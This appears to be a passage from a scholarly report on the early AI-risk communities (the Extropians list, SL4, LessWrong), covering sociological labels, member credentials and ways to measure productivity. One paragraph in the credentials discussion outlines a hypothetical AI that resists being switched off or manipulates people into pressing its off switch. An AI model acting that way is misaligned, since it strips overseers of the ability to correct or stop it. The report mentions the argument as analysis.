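Kadushin's social circle sets the least demanding conditions. Crane herself compared invisible colleges with such circles, so the term describes part of what she found and does not contradict it. The variant that Chubin preferred, the "cultural circle", brings people together around a goal such as science or technology. He took a list of five features from another writer, Bystryn:

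1. A circle has no clear boundaries.
2. Its members interact indirectly, and not everyone has to know everyone else.
3. It has no formal leadership.
4. It has no instituted structures or norms, and it arises because individuals have needs and interests in common.
5. It tends to be "pegged or draped around other structures".

The Extropians list meets most of these criteria. People came and went, many knew one another only through the list, and the list depended on the Extropy Institute, which had leaders although the conversation did not. In 2016 Scott Alexander proposed a definition of the rationalists that also describes something like a circle. Alignment Forum's *rationalist movement* quotes him as defining them as people "who met reading the site Less Wrong" and who tend to spend time together online and sometimes in person. The definition mentions no doctrine or publications.

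LessWrong as a website fits less well. The same entry records that during the 2016 and 2017 discussions about reviving the site, a user called Vaniver became "benevolent dictator for life" and then empowered Oliver Habryka to form a team and build the new version. The title, borrowed from open-source software, was partly a joke, but Vaniver had enough authority to relaunch the site. LessWrong also had written norms and a voting system, and SL4 had an owner who decided what the list was for. "Circle" therefore describes the people better than the places where they talked.

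The great advantage of the term "circle" is that it allows for people moving between groups. Chubin observed that researchers often belong to two or three circles at once, or pass through several during a career, and form new ones as they go. Wei Dai, for example, posted in all three groups, and sorting him into one would miss the connections he made between them. The term also covers contacts that never led to a paper, which were most of the contacts on the lists.

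However, the conditions are so easy to meet that finding a circle is not much of a discovery. A group of friends who collect records would meet all five, and four of the five don't concern the subject the members have in common. The absence of formal leaders can also distract from informal ones, such as Yudkowsky, whose influence on LessWrong did not depend on any title. Crane avoided this difficulty by adding a core to the circle and measuring who was in it.

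### A movement against the mainstream

In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements. They defined these movements partly as "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014). The efforts count as a movement only if other scientists or intellectuals resist them. A movement also has a more or less coherent programme, depends on organised action and lasts for a limited time. It is political in that its members want to change who gets attention, money and posts.

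The theory interested at least one leader of the AI risk community. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website and asked who might put such research to practical use. Frickel thought the obvious users were academic experts who wanted to change the direction of their field. MIRI also wanted to change the direction of AI research, though it was working mostly from outside the field.

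Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when "high-status intellectual actors harbor complaints" about the dominant ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in ways that appeal to people already in the field.

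The first proposition fits AI risk badly. The people who organised SL4 and the Singularity Institute had no standing in academic AI, and most of the prominent supporters came later. Transformer credits a handful of established academics with bringing the subject to mainstream researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded a centre on it at Berkeley in 2016. Frickel and Gross wrote only about what is more likely, so this case does not refute them. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on their article, they expected senior scholars to lead because rebellion is risky and senior scholars can bear the risk. That reasoning may not apply to outsiders, who have no academic career to lose.

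The other three propositions fit these groups better. The money came from private donors instead of universities. Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor, and report that Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of the AI company DeepMind and that Thiel became its first investor. Frickel and Gross had in mind laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments as places where a movement meets recruits. Here the lists, the Singularity Summits and MIRI's workshops served that purpose. The vocabulary also changed, from "Friendly AI" and the Singularity to "safety". Few AI researchers in 2000 would have seen their own concerns in the earlier terms, but people with quite different worries can use the word "safety", judging by Wang's argument.

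Of the labels considered here, "movement" best explains why the groups put so much effort into organisation. In Crane's account, a productive core attracts recruits by doing good research. The Singularity Institute spent years building an audience before it turned to research, which is normal for a movement but odd for an invisible college. The two labels are compatible, since *R5* lists invisible colleges among the organisational resources that Frickel and Gross thought a movement could draw on. The decision theory circle may have been such a resource for MIRI.

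A movement's success, however, is no evidence that its ideas are correct. In Frickel's view, ideas win when their champions organise support for them, not on their own. His example was climate change denial, a movement that had been "tragically successful" at blocking policy despite the scientific evidence. So the spread of concern about AI risk from a few mailing lists to governments shows that its supporters organised well or met with favourable conditions, but it does not show whether they were right in 2000.

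Understanding Society questions whether Frickel and Gross have a general theory or just some generalisations about the conditions that favour movements. It calls for more detail on how particular institutions and networks changed people's minds. It also points out that the study of social mechanisms, its own favoured approach to social science, could count as an emerging movement. That would make the category very wide.

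The word "resistance" is also hard to apply to the three groups. Most uses of the theory concern disputes inside academic fields. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, by Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, for example, applies it to biologists and philosophers who want to revise evolutionary theory and have had heated debates with their colleagues. For years most AI researchers hardly debated the three groups' ideas, because they had not heard of them or did not take them seriously. Being ignored is a kind of obstacle, but it produces little of the open conflict that the theory describes.

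Others use "movement" in a broader, ideological sense. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who worked within the community for ten years and now criticizes it, speaks of a "TESCREAL movement". The acronym covers seven ideologies, including transhumanism, extropianism, rationalism and effective altruism. In Hendrix's podcast, Torres argued that the leading AI companies emerged directly from this movement, and that without it we would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence today. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, which supports the first claim for one company. The second claim is much harder to establish, because I. J. Good had described machines that design better machines three decades before the Extropians had a mailing list, and personal connections cannot show what other people would have done without them.

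### SL4 as a test case

The founding of SL4 shows how much the choice of label affects what a researcher looks for. The list opened in February 2000, ten months after Yudkowsky announced his Singularitarian list to the Extropians.

Someone studying SL4 as a subculture would start with its name. The Extropians already discussed minds greater than human, but SL4 added a rule that only people who were past being shocked were ready for the discussion. This explains why the members wanted a separate list, but not which of them shaped the ideas there.

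Haas's concept hardly applies to SL4. No government had asked for advice, and few outsiders would have regarded the subscribers as experts. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, a recognised expert, came closest to the role Haas describes. But he was warning the public about new technologies, and the subscribers were part of his audience, one of them having forwarded the warning to the list. In the looser sociological sense, though, the subscribers were starting an epistemic community by creating a place to work out and store what they knew.

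If we think of the Extropians as a circle, SL4 was a second circle that formed without breaking up the first. This best explains why the two groups shared members and why the Extropy Institute was willing to lend SL4 a server for its first live chat. But it is a poor description of how SL4 was run, because the list had a leader from its first day. Yudkowsky had created it, set its topic and put that topic ahead of free speech.

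The theory of movements best explains the timing. Yudkowsky had a grievance, that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now. He also had a place to find recruits, since he could announce his first list to people who already took the subject seriously. In July 2000, five months after SL4's first message, he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute. But his grievance was with fellow transhumanists, not with the leading ideas in AI research, and he was about twenty and had no academic position. The movement was just beginning and had not yet confronted AI research, the field it would later try to change.

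Crane would have asked who was producing research on the problem and whether those people connected the others. In February 2000 there was hardly any research to count, so "invisible college" is the least useful label for the founding, although it is more useful for the decision theory circle ten years later.

| Label | What a group needs to qualify | What the label helps to explain | What it leaves out |
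|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible college (Crane) | Researchers in one area who are in touch, with the most productive linking the rest | How ideas and drafts passed between the people who did the research | Readers, organisers and anyone who influenced the area without publishing |
| Epistemic subculture (no settled definition) | Its own standards of evidence, vocabulary and identity, apart from the professions | Why some arguments persuaded insiders and not outsiders | Who influenced whom, and which work meets outside standards |
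| Epistemic community (Haas) | Professionals with recognised expertise, shared beliefs and a policy aim | How specialists gain influence over governments | Groups that nobody yet recognises as experts |
| Epistemic community (looser sociological use) | People who produce and spread knowledge together, with or without credentials | How a group assembles itself, recruits members and gives them an identity | Whether anyone outside has reason to trust its knowledge |
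| Social circle (Kadushin) | Common interests, indirect ties, fuzzy edges and no formal leader | Why the same people turn up on several lists | Informal power, and whether the members produce anything |
| Scientific or intellectual movement (Frickel and Gross) | An organised programme that meets resistance from other intellectuals | Why the groups founded an institute, raised money and recruited | Whether the ideas are correct, and how members developed them |

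## Whether the members lacked credentials

Several of these labels depend on whether a group's members were researchers or recognised experts, and people on all sides tend to assume that most were neither. If a credential means a research degree, an academic post or refereed publications, the assumption is correct for most LessWrong users. It is much less accurate for the best-known people on the Extropians list, although hardly any of them had a credential in AI.

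### Ordinary members

LessWrong's users have surveyed one another since 2009, and the site's *Surveys* page links to most of the results. The 2011 survey had 1,090 respondents. Of these, 38 per cent had no degree yet, 37 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 16 per cent a master's, 6 per cent a doctorate and 2 per cent a professional degree in a subject such as medicine or law. A third were in computing and 16 per cent in the natural sciences. Only 43 people were in AI, and 39 in philosophy.

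Forty-eight respondents taught at a university and 65 had doctorates. Even if the two groups did not overlap, they made up only about 10 per cent of the total. The published results do not cover refereed papers, so some of the other respondents may have had that credential.

The 2012 survey had 1,195 responses and almost the same proportions of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates. Among respondents in computing, 344 did practical work such as programming, 72 were in academic computer science and 39 in AI. The typical respondent was a student or a programmer.

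The latest results are from 2024, when only 279 people responded. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open into January 2026, but LessWrong's list had no results from it by mid-2026. The percentages below are shares of all responses.

| Survey | Responses | No degree | Doctorate | Students | University teachers | Working in or studying AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 418 (38%) | 65 (6%) | 470 (43%) | 48 (4%) | 43 (4%) |
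| 2012 | 1,195 | 388 (32%) | 71 (6%) | 476 (40%) | 54 (5%) | 39 (3%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 139 (25%) | 55 (10%) | 143 (26%) | 23 (4%) | 82 (15%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 76 (27%) | 24 (9%) | 52 (19%) | 8 (3%) | 41 (15%) |

Doctorates were more common in the later surveys, but largely because fewer respondents were students. Students count as uncredentialed in figures like these, even if they are about to finish a doctorate. In 2011 a quarter of respondents were 21 or younger, an age at which few people have any degree. If we leave out the students, assuming none already had a doctorate, the share with doctorates is about 11 per cent in 2011, 10 per cent in 2012, 14 per cent in 2023 and 11 per cent in 2024. Leaving them out makes sense if we want to know what sort of people LessWrong attracted, but less sense if we want to know how much training the site's writers had in 2011, because an undergraduate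 who later became a professor was still an undergraduate then.

Many respondents wrote nothing on the site. In 2011 only 519 are known to have posted, because the rest either had no karma or skipped the question. The 65 people with doctorates could have made up anywhere from none to 12.5 per cent of those 519. In 2012 about 46 per cent of respondents said they only read the site. The published summaries do not compare the education of readers and writers, though anyone could try to with the raw data.

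The respondents were also volunteers. By one count in 2012, 1,390 people had written at least ten comments on LessWrong, but only about 620 of that year's respondents had ever commented. So more than half of those regular commenters had left or not responded. Academics may have been too busy for a long questionnaire, or people with impressive degrees may have been keener to report them, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger. The later surveys are not strictly comparable, since about a quarter of respondents in 2023 found the survey somewhere other than LessWrong. But most members could have had credentials only if non-respondents were very different from respondents.

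No comparable survey of the Extropians seems to exist. In a message to the list titled *The Extropian Principles*, Hanson (1996) mentioned his own surveys of members' personality types and birth order. He guessed that members mainly shared technical understanding and excitement about the future. More replied that he too would like to know what kinds of people were drawn to these ideas, but he doubted that technical understanding set them apart. Hanson had suggested a fuller survey, but when More asked if he was offering to run it, he said he would not do it all by himself.

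Larger surveys of transhumanists came later. The World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom co-founded in 1998, surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005. *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007) reports more than 1,100 responses to questions about their attitudes and religious beliefs. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) describes an online poll of 818 people. These surveys don't show how educated the Extropians were in the 1990s, and no survey of SL4 is even roughly comparable. Claims that ordinary members of the two mailing lists lacked credentials therefore rest on impressions.

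### The leading participants

More is known about the people at the centre. The table covers nine people whom later accounts name as Extropians. It includes Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler because others name them as members, though there is little sign that either posted regularly. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky were also prominent on SL4 and LessWrong.

| Person | Highest degree and field | Work while on the lists | Part in the lists | When credentials came |
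|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | Doctorate, mathematics | Professor at MIT and a founder of AI research | Named as a member | Decades earlier |
| Eric Drexler | Doctorate, molecular nanotechnology | Writer and independent researcher | Named as a member | Doctorate in 1991, Oxford research post later |
| Max More | Doctorate, philosophy | Doctoral student, then head of the Extropy Institute | Regular | Doctorate in 1995 |
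| Robin Hanson | Doctorate, social science | AI researcher, doctoral student, then economics professor | Regular | AI publications by 1991, doctorate in 1997 |
| Nick Bostrom | Doctorate, philosophy | Student, then university lecturer and researcher | Regular | Doctorate in 2000, Oxford post by 2003 |
| Anders Sandberg | Doctorate, computational neuroscience | Doctoral student, then researcher | Regular | Doctorate in 2003, Oxford post in 2006 |
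| Hal Finney | Bachelor's, engineering | Programmer | Regular | None |
| Wei Dai | Bachelor's, computer science | Programmer | Regular | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | Researcher at the institute he co-founded | Regular | No degree, some research papers later |

Six of the nine leading Extropians eventually earned doctorates, so it is misleading to call them amateurs. But most earned them after joining. Among the seven regular participants, only More had a doctorate in 1996. Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg had one by 2005, and Finney, Dai and Yudkowsky never earned one. So in the 1990s, much of the core consisted of graduate students and programmers.

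Graduate students do a lot of the work in academic fields too, but a supervisor in the same field normally trains them. Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg each trained in a university department, but the older researchers there were not teaching them about the risks of superintelligence. The three discussed those risks with one another on the list.

The table probably overstates how many of the most active people had credentials such as doctorates. Later writers tend to name people who became well known, and an academic career is one way to become well known. They would be unlikely to mention a prolific poster who went back to an ordinary job in 1998.

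LessWrong's decision theory circle was similarly mixed, with Dai and Yudkowsky working alongside people from universities.

### Credentials in other subjects

A doctorate in economics or philosophy is an academic credential, but it doesn't show expertise in AI. Of the nine, only Minsky was a recognised authority on AI. Hanson came closest among the regular participants. He had worked on AI and statistics at Lockheed and NASA before his doctorate, and in 1991, the year he joined the list, he co-wrote a paper for a leading AI conference. Sandberg's field, computational neuroscience, overlaps with research on neural networks. Bostrom's first degree included AI alongside philosophy, mathematics and logic, as Ough (2025) notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who study global disasters.

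How much a lack of credentials matters depends on the question, as a later problem shows. Suppose an AI with an off switch always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is by the AI's own goals. If its designers give shutdown too little utility, the AI will resist being switched off, and if they give it too much, the AI will try to make people press the switch. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on extreme risks from AI, adds that making the AI indifferent to shutdown does not help either, because it can then take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

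An economist or philosopher who knows decision theory can check this argument without knowing how to program. But the argument applies only to machines that maximise expected utility, and judging whether future AI systems will do so requires knowing how people build and train them. Burden and colleagues themselves point out that humans, who are intelligent, do not obviously maximise expected utility. An AI researcher would be better placed to judge whether future systems will, though in 2000 an AI researcher would also have been guessing about systems that did not exist.

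The early discussions show the same division. Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral is largely a philosophical question, so Bostrom's training was relevant. Hanson's economics helped him argue about how quickly one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, but the answer also depends on how hard it is to improve an AI, which economics alone cannot settle. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the core members as unqualified because their doctorates were in other fields, but it would be equally wrong to treat any doctorate as proof of expertise in AI risk.

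### Before there was a field

Nobody could have had a specialised credential in AI risk in 2000. No university offered a degree in it, and the subject had no journal or established research centre. Burden and colleagues describe almost all thinking about human-level AI before the millennium as very speculative, including that of the mathematician Alan Turing, who admitted he had no very convincing arguments for his views. They see a shift in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to describe future AI systems in terms of decision theory and probability.

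Credentials in neighbouring subjects did not necessarily get these ideas taken seriously. Vernor Vinge was a professor of computer science when he warned in 1993 that superhuman machines might cause human extinction. Yet, as Burden and colleagues recount, the astronomer Martin Rees placed him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Rees did not dismiss the whole topic, since he was himself worried about technological disasters.

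The Extropians had no credentials in AI risk, but neither did anyone else, so this does not set them apart. Their lack of credentials in AI is more informative, because universities had been training AI researchers for decades and few of the regular participants took that route. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute from 2000, but he had co-founded it, so the job was not evidence that anyone else had assessed his work.

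### The Future of Humanity Institute

The first academic posts for this kind of work came mainly from Oxford, where Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, April 2005) traced the movement's origins to prehistoric burials, and he signed it as a member of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

That same year James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave the university more than £70 million, its largest donation until then. According to Ough, a small part of the money paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years. Bostrom wanted "brainpower especially", and a willingness to work on subjects that had no clear method yet. His researchers did not have to teach, and over time they faced less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways.

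Sandberg was one of the first to join. Members of the philosophy faculty interviewed him in July 2005, and he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. He started in January 2006. Drexler joined later, and both stayed until the institute closed. A former Extropian was employing other former Extropians, so posts at the institute were partly recognition from within the network. But Oxford's philosophers had a say in at least one of the appointments, and they had no obvious reason to favour people from a mailing list.

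Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler all had doctorates before they worked at the institute, where they could study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, as a full-time academic job. The institute did much less for people without degrees. Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom but did not get a post there. Ough describes their co-authorship as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academia. Yudkowsky's own status hardly changed, but someone who rejected his arguments because he had no degree could now find some of them in the work of an Oxford philosopher.

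In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving mental abilities. It turned more towards AI in the early 2010s, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. By then some of the institute's researchers were also doing experimental work on AI. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped to develop a method of training AI systems on human judgements, which companies later used in large language models.

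The Future of Humanity Institute's academic standing always depended on Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed it. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years, and in its closing statement it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Philosophers had thus provided the first secure academic base for a subject largely about computers, and AI researchers only later began to add their own credentials.

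### What each view has to concede

Most LessWrong users were not trained researchers, and even the core mostly lacked training in AI. The groups could still count as an invisible college on Crane's definition, because she selected her scientists by what they had published, so someone without a degree could qualify by publishing in the area. But calling them an invisible college should not imply that the groups' ideas had already passed the tests that university scientists face.

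Several leading Extropians had doctorates and did academic research in other fields. Anyone who argues that the groups produced too little research to count as invisible colleges therefore has to point to how little these members published about AI risk while they were on the lists, not to a lack of credentials.

The case for calling the Extropians a school is weaker than the case for LessWrong. Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg had careers that did not depend on Yudkowsky, and he had fewer formal qualifications than any of them. It is easier to imagine readers deferring to him on LessWrong, where many users were students. But their youth and inexperience do not prove that they deferred, and qualified people can defer too. Skinner's followers were professional psychologists with their own journal.

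Calling the groups a "subculture" requires acknowledging that they overlapped with universities from early on. Haas's term "epistemic community" has the opposite problem, because it requires recognised expertise and the groups had little of it in 2000. Bostrom came much closer to meeting that requirement by 2015, when the United Nations committee heard from him. But that was recognition for one philosopher and his institute, and it doesn't show that SL4's subscribers had recognised expertise fifteen years earlier.

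### The position in 2026

Many people who work on AI risk today have research posts at universities, AI companies or nonprofits. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, separately from the wider effective altruism community. It would have been hard to find enough professional researchers on the subject for a separate survey on SL4 in 2000.

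LessWrong's own users have changed in a similar way. The share working in or studying AI rose from about 4 per cent in 2011 to 15 per cent in 2024. *2022 survey results*, which had a small sample, gives 18 per cent of those who answered the question. The share teaching at universities did not rise between 2011 and 2024, but the share in nonprofit work rose from 3 per cent to about 10 per cent, which suggests that some of the growth in professional work took place outside universities. The samples are too small and too different to measure the change precisely, and not everyone in AI works on its risks.

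In 2000 nobody could train to study the dangers of superintelligence, so one could infer little about a person's ability or commitment from their lack of a qualification in the subject. Today a student can write a doctoral thesis on AI safety under a supervisor who works on it. Outsiders may still have good ideas, but they can no longer say they lack training because there was nowhere to get it.

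## Measuring productivity without journals and citations

To find out whether the two mailing lists or LessWrong had a core in Crane's sense, one first has to identify their most productive members. Crane counted papers, but there is no agreed way to count emails, posts and essays.

Paper counts are useful because a paper is a roughly standard unit. Editors expect each one to contain a certain amount of new material, and referees reject some of those that fall short. An email can be anything from a one-line joke to a long technical argument, so a simple count of documents would give Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* the same weight as a one-line message.

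Papers also list references, so an outsider can trace who used whose work. People on a mailing list seldom needed references because everyone had read the same thread, and a member could take up an idea without naming whoever had suggested it. A dozen people might have altered the idea before somebody wrote it up properly. Akrich's approach of treating the whole discussion as the unit of analysis suits this well, but it doesn't show which participants were productive, and Crane's account depends on ranking people.

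### Messages sent

Counting messages is the easiest substitute for counting papers and citations. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* at first held about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years, before its maker added the successor list. Price's square-root rule predicts that the 45 or so most prolific authors wrote half of those messages.

| Group | Authors | Messages | Messages per author |
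|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 45 | 65,000 | about 1,440 |
| Everyone else | 1,955 | 65,000 | about 33 |

On these figures, a member of the elite sent a message every two days for eight years, while each of the others sent about four a year. Nobody seems to have published the actual number of messages per author, although the archive is online and counting the messages would not be hard.

The prediction may not hold for emails. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out exactly what pattern of output would satisfy Price's rule and found no evidence that scientists' publications follow it. The idea of a square-root elite is also much older than the study of science. According to *Price and Rousseau*, a note on its history, Jean-Jacques Rousseau used it in *The Social Contract* for the number of people who take part in government.

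Even if 45 people did write half the messages, they might not have been a core of the kind Crane described. Suppose each author's output is inversely proportional to their rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The second most active author then writes half as much as the first, the third writes a third as much, and so on. The share written by the top 45 out of 2,000 is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/45) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2000) ≈ 4.39 ÷ 8.18 ≈ 54 per cent

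This is close to the half that Price's rule predicts. The most active author would have sent about 15,900 messages and the forty-fifth only about 350, but the table's average of 1,440 would be the same if all 45 had written equally. A list could therefore satisfy the rule whether one author dominated it or dozens contributed equally, and that difference matters a good deal for deciding whether the group was a college or a school.

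The only per-author figures found for this report come from the Extropians list's own weekly statistics. One set survives because a subscriber forwarded it to another mailing list, remarking that the Extropians had gone quiet. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) records 24 messages from 21 posters that week. Three posters sent two messages each and the other 18 sent one. The square root of 21 is a little under five, and the five most active posters sent eight messages, a third of the total instead of half.

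We can infer almost nothing about the list as a whole from this. With so few messages, nobody had much chance to post far more than the others, and an average week in the later archive has more than 300. One of the 21 "posters" was also the list's own administrative address. The result also changes if we measure the amount of text. The five people who wrote most produced 51 per cent of it, almost exactly what Price's rule predicts. Max More wrote 18 per cent of the week's text in a single message, so he ranks first by volume but is not in the top ten by number of messages.

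Message counts also don't reflect what the messages were about. In an informal experiment reported in *META*, Sandberg (2001) stopped posting to the Extropians list for a day and sorted everyone else's posts. Of 117 posts, he judged nine to be unequivocally extropian and another 22 somewhat related. Most of the rest were banter or concerned politics, terrorism, religion and semantics. Many of the most relevant posts were copied from elsewhere, including one by Jaron Lanier, whom Sandberg called one of the movement's main critics. A subscriber could therefore have ranked high even on a count of relevant messages by forwarding other people's work.

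That day was unusual. It fell less than a month after the attacks of 11 September, and Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, pointed out that it was also his birthday, which accounted for some of the noise. If the ratio of nine posts in 117 held across the whole archive, about 10,000 of the 130,000 messages would have dealt directly with the list's declared subject, and fewer with AI.

Subscribers knew that counting messages was crude. In a 2002 thread about people who posted too much, *Re: META: List Overposting*, one subscriber defended a limit on posting as "a poor metric, but it's better than none". That may be a fair way to run a mailing list, but counting messages could be worse than no measure for finding the core if the people who posted most were not the ones whose ideas mattered.

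### Replies and links

A reply shows at least that somebody read a message and thought it worth answering. In *List sociograms* (2002), Sandberg used replies to map the Extropians list. This may be the only network analysis of any of the three groups published at the time. He linked two people if one had answered the other, with a stronger link for repeated answers. A program then placed people with strong links close together on the screen.

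Data from January showed a small core of heavy posters who responded mostly to one another, surrounded by regulars and then by occasional posters. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, nearly always ended up in the centre. But many of the posters Sandberg considered really influential, such as Greg Burch, were outside the core, so he concluded that "power" on the list was not centralised, even though activity was.

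If Sandberg was right, the busiest Extropians were not a core in Crane's sense, and counting messages or replies would pick out the wrong people as leading members. The evidence is thin, though. He had one month of data, which by his own account left out or underestimated quite a few people, and he relied on his own impression of who was influential. Crane asked a whole population of scientists whom they had learned from, while Sandberg's remark gives only one person's view, though a very well-informed one.

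Reply counts have their own bias, because disagreement attracts more replies than agreement does. A message that settled a question might have received none. Sandberg also mapped a single day, 1 August 2002, and found five people at the centre having a "somewhat heated exchange".

The archives also introduce errors. Bradbury complained that the archive software had separated one reply to Sandberg's experiment from the conversation because its subject line was slightly different. A program could repair many such breaks, since subscribers usually quoted the message they were answering. The dates in *Extropians By Subject*, an index to 1,633 messages, run from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders had set their computer clocks wrong. In May 2002 a subscriber found that one archive had no messages from March onward, though other copies have messages from that spring.

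The core's membership also changed. Rogers (2002) recalled in *Past Extropians* that when he joined, a number of core contributors actively steered discussion towards extropian subjects, which helped newcomers like him. By 2002 these people had almost stopped posting, because they were too busy or found little of value on the list. Their replacements were more interested in side issues. So Sandberg's map shows who was active after many of the formative members had left, and a count over all eight years would mix the two generations.

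LessWrong authors could link to earlier posts. A link is more like a citation than a reply is, because the writer has chosen to send readers to a particular text. Counting links would show which posts people used as references, but it would favour whoever wrote the standard explanation of an idea over whoever thought of it. It would also count a link to a mistake the same as a link to a discovery. The method works less well for the mailing lists, where most of the old web links are dead. LessWrong's votes measure readers' approval more directly, but they also affect which posts people see, so they are partly a means of control.

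### Citations and thanks in papers

When a paper cites a forum post, the post was clearly useful to someone doing formal research. But few posts lead to papers, and researchers who learn something from a forum may prefer to cite a later, more respectable source. A citation may also not name the person responsible. A program that counted citations by author would not have credited Wei Dai for Armstrong's reference to the LessWrong wiki.

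Acknowledgements show some of what citations miss. *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (Danús, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used the acknowledgements in journal articles to approximate the ties of an invisible college. It found that the publications of scholars disconnected from this network had less impact, and that informal ties provided support that co-authorship does not capture. Causation may run in both directions, since successful scholars probably find it easier to get colleagues to read their drafts.

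A co-authorship network would leave out everyone the FairBot paper thanks for reading drafts, including Slepnev, whose proof it uses. Adding the acknowledgements would include them, but only as readers of drafts, so Slepnev would look the same as someone thanked for fixing a few typing errors. Acknowledgements also require a paper, and most discussions on the Extropians list and SL4 never led to one, so the people who contributed to them received no formal thanks.

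### Removing the most productive members

The archives would allow a fairly direct test of whether the three groups depended on a core, as Crane's research areas did. Nobody seems to have run this test, which would go roughly as follows.

1. Combine the different names and addresses that each person used, and keep only the messages about AI risk.
2. Link two people if each has answered the other in several separate discussions, so that a single quarrel does not count as a working relationship.
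3. Rank people by their contribution, for instance by how many substantial arguments they wrote or how many of their ideas others took up.
4. Remove the few at the top, and find the largest set of remaining people who can still reach one another through links.
5. Repeat the exercise with the same number of people chosen at random, and with networks that keep each person's number of links but rearrange them at random.

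Suppose there are 100 people and we remove the ten most productive. If 80 of the other 90 still form one connected network, the group did not depend on those ten. If the largest connected set remaining has only 15 people, while removing ten people at random usually leaves about 80 connected, the productive members were holding the group together much as Crane described. If removing Yudkowsky alone has the same effect, the network was centered on him. That would fit a school better than an invisible college, although it would not prove that anyone accepted his ideas uncritically.

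The ranking in the third step has to be independent of how many links each person has, because removing the best-connected people damages almost any network, whether or not they produced anything. Running the test separately for each year would also make sense, given how much the core of the Extropians changed.

The random comparisons matter just as much, as Roytburg and Miller inadvertently show in their study of AI safety and AI ethics papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps and found that 88.1 per cent passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. After they removed 200 of the best-connected authors, the figure fell to 50.8 per cent, and they call the links between the camps extremely fragile. But when they rewired the network at random, keeping each author's number of ties, the figure fell further, from 77.0 to 18.3 per cent. One would therefore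 expect a steep fall even in a network with no special go-betweens.

They also report that removing 100 people cut the share of chains passing through the top 1 per cent of authors from 58.0 per cent to zero. The top 1 per cent of their 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so the 100 probably included all of them. The share also fell to zero in the random networks.

Even a well-designed test of a mailing list could show only who connected the people who argued in public. Subscribers received every message, so two people could influence each other for years without exchanging a reply. Some also knew each other outside the list. Rogers, for example, shared an office with one former member and knew many others in person.

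### Studies of alignment writing

Researchers have measured the later literature on AI alignment more thoroughly than the early lists. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 research papers and about 28,250 posts from LessWrong. They used unsupervised analysis, in which software groups documents by their wording without preset categories. They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Researchers used different media to share ideas quickly, which made the field hard for newcomers to survey.

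The collection had three Alignment Forum posts for every paper. A study limited to papers would therefore have missed three-quarters of the items, even leaving out LessWrong, where many posts have nothing to do with AI. Most people contributed little, while six authors had more than 60 items each. Crane found the same uneven output among the rural sociologists, but it is also common among people who write for pleasure, so it is weak evidence of a college. By 2022 the field also had institutes, salaries and a forum of its own, so we cannot use these figures to tell who was productive on SL4 twenty years earlier.

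Newer studies face the same difficulty. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, it could use everything from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no refereed conference devoted exclusively to it, and its latest work often appears as preprints and blog posts, so the study combined an existing collection of refereed safety papers with papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. This is sensible, but the choice of whom to include partly determines who will look productive. Crane's critics made a similar complaint about how she drew the boundary of a research area.

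Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, they classed 72 as coexistence, 59 as constructive attempts to bridge the fields and 32 as outright confrontation. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and many papers on narrow technical problems would have no reason to mention it. The percentage is therefore better evidence of what authors leave out than of their attitudes.

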